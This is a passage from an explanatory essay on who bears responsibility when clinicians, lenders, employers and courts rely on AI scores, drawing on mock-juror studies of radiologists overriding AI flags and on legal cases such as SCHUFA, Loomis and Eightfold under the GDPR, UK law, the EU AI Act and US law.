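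Both rates can mislead a jury. In the example, 59 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, so a flag raises the risk from 6 percent to 50, but a false discovery rate of 50 percent makes the flag sound uninformative. If a radiologist then reads the flagged scan and sees nothing, the risk is still 10 percent, which is higher than the 6 percent before the flag. This assumes that radiologists miss 1 bleed in 10, correctly clear 9 healthy scans in 10 and make their mistakes independently of the AI.

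Even a useless AI can have a low false omission rate. If only 1 percent of patients have a bleed, an AI that clears every scan has a false omission rate of 1 percent but never finds a bleed. Jurors would also need to know how common bleeds are and what share of them the AI catches.

### Reading the scan once or twice

Bernstein and colleagues published their follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the study's case, in which a 50-year-old had signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give a blood-thinning drug, which can worsen a bleed, so they first ordered a scan to rule one out. The AI correctly flagged a bleed, but the radiologist reported none, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

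In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read the scan once before seeing the flag and again afterward. The radiologist found nothing on any reading. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 (74.7 percent) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 percent) who read the second. The lower figure is close to the 56.3 percent from the earlier study's version without AI, so the extra reading seems to have removed the whole penalty.

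It is not clear why. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. But jurors cannot have seen deference in the single-reading version, because the radiologist contradicted the machine. The two versions also differ in both the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's flag. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* allows that an interpretation before the AI's output might be enough. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would help separate the explanations.

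### Whether the radiologist owed a second look

Jurors may be right to blame a radiologist more after a flag. The researchers told participants that radiologists must use the care and skill ordinary "under the circumstances", and a warning is one of the circumstances. If a colleague pointed at the scan and said "there's a bleed", we would expect the radiologist to examine that spot and, if still unsure, to ask someone else or order another scan. A flag that raises the probability of a bleed from 6 to 50 percent creates a similar duty, which a radiologist without AI does not have.

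However, this duty cannot explain the follow-up. Both radiologists read the scan after seeing the flag, so both responded to the warning. The extra reading in the second version came before the flag appeared. Participants may have assumed that the radiologist who read the scan once had dismissed the flag, but the stories apparently gave them no reason to think so.

Jurors also know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality to jurors, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. If an AI flagged the abnormality, the file shows that it was pointed out at the time. Jurors see only the overrides that ended badly. In the example above, a radiologist who rejects a hundred flags after reading the scans is right in 90 cases, and none of those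 90 patients has a reason to sue.

The jurors are right to expect a radiologist to respond to a warning, but disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that the radiologist failed to respond. What the radiologist did after seeing the warning would be better evidence, and a line in the file could record it.

### Advice about a dose

In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), American adults read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

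Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The average ratings were:

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
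|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Large dose | Large dose | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Large dose | Standard dose | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Standard dose | Large dose | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Respondents judged a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice no more favorably than one who followed the AI's advice and gave five times as much. In 2020 they judged the first doctor slightly less favorably. The bottom row is less informative about AI because that doctor departed from both ordinary practice and the AI's recommendation. Among American adults, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in about three years, so these attitudes may not be stable.

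All of these are *vignette studies*, in which people read a short story and answer questions about it. Participants don't hear opposing experts argue about whether a careful doctor would have seen the bleed, and they don't have to persuade eleven other jurors. Most real malpractice suits settle before trial, though Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict influences the settlement. The stories cover three invented patients, all of whom have already come to harm. The studies can therefore suggest how a detail in the file shifts opinion, but not how often doctors would lose in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November 2026 that there were still few legal precedents to compare them with.

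### Agreement as protection

Even without accurate figures, doctors can tell that they risk blame by disagreeing with an AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. *Defensive agreement* means accepting a machine's judgment to avoid blame, despite having better reasons to reject it. If a radiologist orders a needless scan because an AI wrongly flagged an image, the patient suffers the anxiety and usually has nothing to sue over.

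In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists follow AI results more often when those results are kept. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions months apart, first without AI and then with fake AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Before one session, the researchers told them that the AI's results would be deleted. On the eight X-rays with a false alarm, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 51 percent of the time without AI, 80.5 percent when they thought the results would be deleted and 86 percent when they thought the results would be kept.

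The last difference was statistically significant, but the analysis included only five radiologists, so it amounts to about two readings out of 40. Most of the harm came from the wrong results, whether or not anyone kept them. The radiologists also had no real lawsuit to fear, so the effect could be larger in a hospital. Bernstein and colleagues present deletion as one way to reduce such errors, but deleting the results would also destroy evidence that an injured patient may need. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of what the AI found.

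One hospital in Shenzhen has written the incentive to follow AI recommendations into its rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* explains that a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong, the hospital reviews how to share the liability.

Suppose that under such a rule, a doctor's penalty for a mistake is 2 after overriding the AI and 1 after agreeing with it. In 100 conflicts where the doctor has a 60 percent chance of being right, always overriding leads to 40 mistakes and a total penalty of 80, while always agreeing leads to 60 mistakes and a total penalty of 60. Agreeing is safer for the doctor, although 20 more patients get the wrong treatment. Overriding becomes safer only when the doctor is more than two-thirds sure. The rule therefore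 has little effect on doctors who are nearly certain and mostly affects those whose doubts are reasonable but not overwhelming.

Agreeing with the AI does not fully protect a doctor from blame either. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, the organisational psychologist Shefali Patil says that a doctor who rejects the AI and is wrong has to explain why, while a doctor who follows a faulty AI is responsible because the AI is not a human being. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. Such laws would help a doctor who followed a faulty AI but not one who rejected a correct AI, and they could increase the pressure to agree by making agreement safer.

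### What the second reading does for the patient

Reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer may protect the radiologist from blame, but the follow-up study did not test whether it protects patients. Bernstein and colleagues presume that it does, because a first reading would keep the radiologist from anchoring on the AI's answer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that this needs more research and that reading twice takes longer.

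The German mammography study gives some support for a second reading, since radiologists who looked again after an alert found cancers in scans they had first read as normal. But the study compared this with having no alert, whereas a hospital choosing a procedure needs to compare two readings with one reading after the alert. Another look also catches some of a machine's mistakes more easily than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist corrected the AI's false alarm for 29 of 46 large, harmless calcium deposits but only 9 of 42 harmless masses.

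What happens when a physician and the AI disagree may matter more than the number of readings. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten written cases, see GPT-5.2's diagnosis and then revise their own if the two differed. Physicians told at the start that they were fully responsible got 59.6 percent right, against 59.2 percent in the control group. A group told that it shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6 percent. The group that got reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed did best, at 71.7 percent.

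This result gives reason to doubt that the threat of blame makes doctors more accurate. The success of the reminders is harder to interpret. Each group had only 24 physicians, and those who got reminders also changed their diagnoses more often, so part of their gain may have come from following a good model. But the equal-responsibility group changed its diagnoses about as often and did worst.

A hospital can check whether its second readings make a difference by counting how often they change the first reading and how often the change is right. If they almost never change it, or if the first reading lasts four seconds, the procedure mainly makes the file look better. A hotline could make the same comparison. Douglas County's staff already had instructions to reach an assessment before opening the score, so the agency would only have to record that assessment.

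### Users, developers and machines

The mock jurors could blame only the radiologist. When people can choose among several parties, they tend to blame more than one. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, asked who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI. Respondents most often named the clinician (77.4 percent), followed by the developer (49.5 percent) and the institution (28.3 percent).

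Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. Participants blamed both users and developers heavily. Blame for developers depended mostly on whether the decision seemed unfair, and blame for users on how harmful it seemed. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense. A simple explanation of the AI's decision affected blame only if it revealed discrimination, which increased blame for the humans but not for the machine.

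People hold a decision-maker slightly more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) used a scale on which 50 means that the adviser and the decision-maker are equally responsible, and lower numbers mean that the decision-maker is more responsible. When someone followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 if the adviser was human and 35.7 if it was an AI. The difference is tiny, and it did not change how much people punished the decision-maker.

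Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people put more blame on the party that advises or the party that acts. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told the other to make money, and the other decided to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether human or AI. But *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people blamed advisers and decision-makers in bail cases to a similar degree, again whether they were human or AI. The roles may have mattered in the first study because the adviser never suggested a crime.

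Organisations can also affect how much blame they get. Cambridge Judge Business School describes research in which people held a hospital more responsible for an injury when AI was involved than when only a doctor was. They held it less responsible if the doctor had combined the AI's output with an independent assessment. A hospital therefore has a reason to advertise that its doctors make up their own minds, even if their schedules make this impossible. The doctors would then become moral crumple zones. For example, if a hospital requires two readings of every scan but allows time for only one, jurors may think better of the hospital, even though the radiologist has signed for a second reading that hardly took place.

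## What the law counts as the decision

Mock jurors judge the radiologist because the radiologist read the scan. In other disputes, a court must first determine which act was the decision. If a bank turns down nearly everyone with a low credit score, the bank's refusal may be the decision and the score only advice, or the score may itself have been the decision, made before anyone at the bank opened the file. The answer affects who owes the applicant an explanation and whether the applicant can challenge the score as well as the refusal.

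### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

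The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether SCHUFA itself made such decisions. It found that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

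The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have that information.

The ruling shifts duties from the lender who signs the contract to the company that calculates the score. SCHUFA may produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Otherwise they are prohibited, even if nobody complains. SCHUFA must be able to explain the logic involved. The safeguards include sound statistics, the correction of errors, and a right to put one's case to a human and challenge the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised these scores, so it did not outlaw credit scoring.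 In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, it added that handing over a formula is not an adequate explanation. If a company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must see the material and weigh both sides' interests.

This seems right about the score's contents, because SCHUFA chose the records and the weights. But whether a lender draws strongly on a score depends on the lender. Suppose two banks each receive applications from 100 people with the same low score, and the first bank refuses 97 of them while the second refuses 50. SCHUFA did the same thing for both groups, yet its score is probably a decision at the first bank and advice at the second. SCHUFA cannot control how lenders use its scores, although it could ask them.

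A refusal rate is also ambiguous evidence, because a careful loan officer who reads every file could refuse 97 people too. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so different facts could lead to a different result.

Under this test, a score like Douglas County's, which caseworkers mostly ignored, would probably still count as advice. Allegheny County's default for scores of 18 or more would be harder to classify, though supervisors' regular overrides count against calling it a decision. A European child-protection agency would face a further difficulty, because the GDPR's preamble says solely automated measures of this kind "should not concern a child". This wording was presumably meant to protect children from profiling, although the agency would be using profiling for their protection.

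### When a human counts as involved

An organisation can try to avoid a rule about solely automated decisions by adding a person to the process. The law firm Pinsent Masons observed that, for this reason, many AI systems produce recommendations and a human makes the final decision.

The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR now addresses token human involvement by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it (*Rights of the data subject*). Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

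According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, an employer must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change it. A caseworker with ninety seconds per report might meet both conditions and still not know that the score leaves out the nurse's call. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, mentions evidence of inconsistent practice on human involvement. Ministers can declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time and information, or to accept a quick glance as sufficient.

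If nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision, the organisation must tell people about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. But the organisation no longer needs a special justification to automate most decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards." The Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this removes an existing right for all decisions except those that use specially protected data, such as health records.

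The new approach has a reasonable defence, since an automatic approval rarely hurts the applicant and someone who is refused can ask for a person to review the decision. However, it relies more on applicants to challenge refusals, and they may lack the time or knowledge to do so.

The UK test also focuses on the signer, whereas the SCHUFA ruling applies to the scorer. If a loan officer seriously considers an application but relies on a score computed from somebody else's debts, the decision is not solely automated, and the new safeguards may not apply. The scorer's position is less clear. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* reports that the ICO's draft guidance defines "decision" broadly, which might include some scores. The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but need not follow it.

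### The duty to inquire

British public bodies have another duty, which applies even when a person is fully involved. It comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. Lexis+'s *Judicial review and the Tameside duty* summarises Lord Diplock's test as requiring a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this to software. An authority may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from, whether they are relevant or how good they are. If an English council used the score in our example, it should at least know that the score of 16 was calculated without the nurse's allegation and tell the caseworkers, though it would not need to understand every weight in the model. Douglas County's staff would be in a weak position under this test,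 because some of them did not know which records went into the score.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied a similar duty to police use of facial recognition in South Wales. Equality law required the police to look into whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the court held that they had not done enough. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reasons for this but held that the police could not pass their duty to anyone else. It also held that having an officer check each match was not enough, because officers make mistakes too.

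The duty to inquire falls on the public authority that could have refused to buy an unexplained tool. It binds only public bodies, so it does not help someone turned down by a private bank or employer. Judges also usually let an authority decide how much to investigate, unless no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A person who wins a challenge may only get a new decision from the same authority.

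### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem before any decision takes place. Article 14 requires the providers of *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
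- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

Most of these duties are owed to the overseer by the provider and the organisation using the system. The provider has to make oversight possible, and under Article 26 the organisation has to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a better division than making a caseworker answer for a tool that nobody has explained. But the text sets no minimum time per case, though a regulator could read "support" to include a smaller caseload.

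Article 14 applies whether the score is itself the decision or only advice to the person deciding, so a company cannot avoid it by adding a human signature. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision from the organisation using it.

The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EU legislators took up the proposal in 2026, so older accounts that give 2026 as the starting date may be wrong.

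### Loomis and the judge's other reasons

The best-known American ruling treats the score as advice. Police linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them before sending him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed the factors.

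In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat a score as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Besides requiring the five written warnings, the court required judges to state other factors that independently support the sentence. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

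SCHUFA and Loomis both concern how much a score determines a decision, but they assign responsibility differently. In Europe, the company that produces a score has duties if the score largely determines the outcome. In Wisconsin, the judge must ensure that a score does not determine the sentence. The company has no duties to the defendant under the ruling, although only the company knows how the score's factors are weighted.

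It is also hard to tell whether a judge has complied. Almost any sentencing file contains reasons for prison besides the score, and a judge may find them more convincing after seeing a high score. Some of these reasons, such as a long criminal record, are already counted in the score.

The court addressed the right to contest by saying that Loomis could check the information about him, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. He could therefore have corrected a wrong date or a conviction that was not his, but he could not find out whether the tool had given too much weight to accurate information.

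### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers assess candidates. They try to avoid the question of how much a score influenced the decision by relying on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers.

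The *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint* alleges that Eightfold scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", using information they never supplied, such as social media profiles and location data. It also alleges that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates, and that applicants have no meaningful chance to see or dispute the reports. The applicants argue that these are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act's definition covers certain information about a person's character or personal characteristics that is used, or expected to be used, as "a factor" in deciding eligibility for a job.

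"A factor" is a much easier test to meet than "draws strongly". A score could count as a consumer report even if a recruiter read every application carefully. Eightfold would then have duties because it compiled reports, regardless of how its customers used them, and applicants could see and dispute what it had reported about them.

Eightfold denies that the law applies. It argues in its motion to dismiss that its software analyses information from applicants for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company also denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports.

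None of this is a ruling. The case moved from California state court to federal court, and in April Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) described it as still at the pleading stage. Eightfold filed its reply on 9 July, and Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October. Federal guidance from 2024 supported the applicants' general approach, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, according to FindLaw.

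TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should deal with this problem. A law written for credit bureaus may fit hiring software badly. But the complaint quotes a warning in the Congressional Record for 1970 about people reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine", so the worry about computers was present from the start.

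Even if the applicants win, the result may depend on where Eightfold got its data. A company that scored people using only their CVs might fall outside the Act. Its ranking could still keep just as many applications from being read, and low-ranked applicants would have the same complaint.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. This resembles SCHUFA, since the more employers hand over to the software, the stronger the case for holding its maker to the employers' duties. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*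 reports that a further order in June 2026 dismissed only part of the case, and the applicants still have to prove discrimination.

### When the machine is better than the doctor

In negligence law, the question is whether doctors must follow a machine's advice if the machine is more accurate than they are.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Amelie Berz argues that accuracy alone does not create such a duty in English law. A doctor is not negligent merely for being wrong. Under two leading cases, *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997), a doctor generally avoids negligence by following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, provided the practice has a logical basis.

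Berz's main reason is that a machine may be better than the average doctor but worse than a particular doctor, or worse for a particular patient. Suppose one patient in twenty belongs to a certain group, and doctors are right about 88 percent of patients both inside and outside it. A machine is right about 70 percent of patients in the group and 93 percent of the rest. The machine is right more often overall, for about 92 percent of patients, but a general duty to follow it would make care worse for the group.

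The point about patients is stronger than the point about doctors. English law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent member of the profession, as Berz explains, and does not lower the standard for less skilled doctors. If the machine had to be compared with each doctor individually, the weakest doctors could also argue that nobody had proved it better than them, even though their patients would gain most from its help.

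Berz would recognise a duty when regulators have approved a tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors can understand both its limits and the reasons for a particular output. A doctor who then departed from it would have to explain why. It would be a good explanation that the patient differed from those the tool was built for, but mere unease would not be enough. Following an endorsed tool would normally be reasonable, unless its output conflicted with other clinical signs or the doctor used it outside its intended scope.

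This leaves the first judgment about reliability to institutions that can test a tool on thousands of patients, which no doctor can do alone. Some mock jurors seemed to treat every disagreement with an accurate machine as a fault, and this approach avoids that. The drawback is delay, because doctors have no duty to follow a tool that would save lives until an institution endorses it, however strong the evidence.

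Berz also discusses *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to carry out the noise assessments that the law required, and the court therefore viewed the injured worker's evidence more favourably. A court could treat a hospital the same way if it fails to keep required records of an AI's output. The AI Act will help to establish that duty in the EU, because it requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The rule in *Keefe* gives hospitals a reason to preserve the evidence an injured patient would need, and it is fairer than asking the patient to prove what happened inside a machine they never saw.

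Patients may also have a right to know about a tool's weaknesses before it affects them. Berz argues that if a tool is known to perform worse for a patient's group, doctors may have to disclose this as a risk of the treatment.

### What there is to contest

Suppose the parents in our example learn about the score of 16 and want to challenge it. They might object that one of the past investigations on file concerned another family with the same surname. They might accept the file but object that the model treats three investigations that found nothing as a sign of danger. Or they might object that the agency sets its threshold too low and so sends investigators to too many families.

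The law is most useful for the first objection. OQ asked for the erasure of wrong data, Loomis could check his answers, and disputes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act are mainly about whether information is accurate and complete. The second objection requires knowing how the score works, and the SCHUFA ruling is more helpful for this than the Loomis decision. Even then, a human reviewer at the scoring company may be able to explain the formula but not change it for one family. These rules give an individual little say over a threshold, which is a choice about everyone's risks and should be debated publicly.

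People also have to know that a score exists. New York's agency does not tell parents that an algorithm flagged their case, and the Eightfold complaint alleges that applicants may not know the company exists. A notice sent with every refusal or investigation would help, but people will correct only the mistakes that hurt them, so the agency has to look for scores that are too low.
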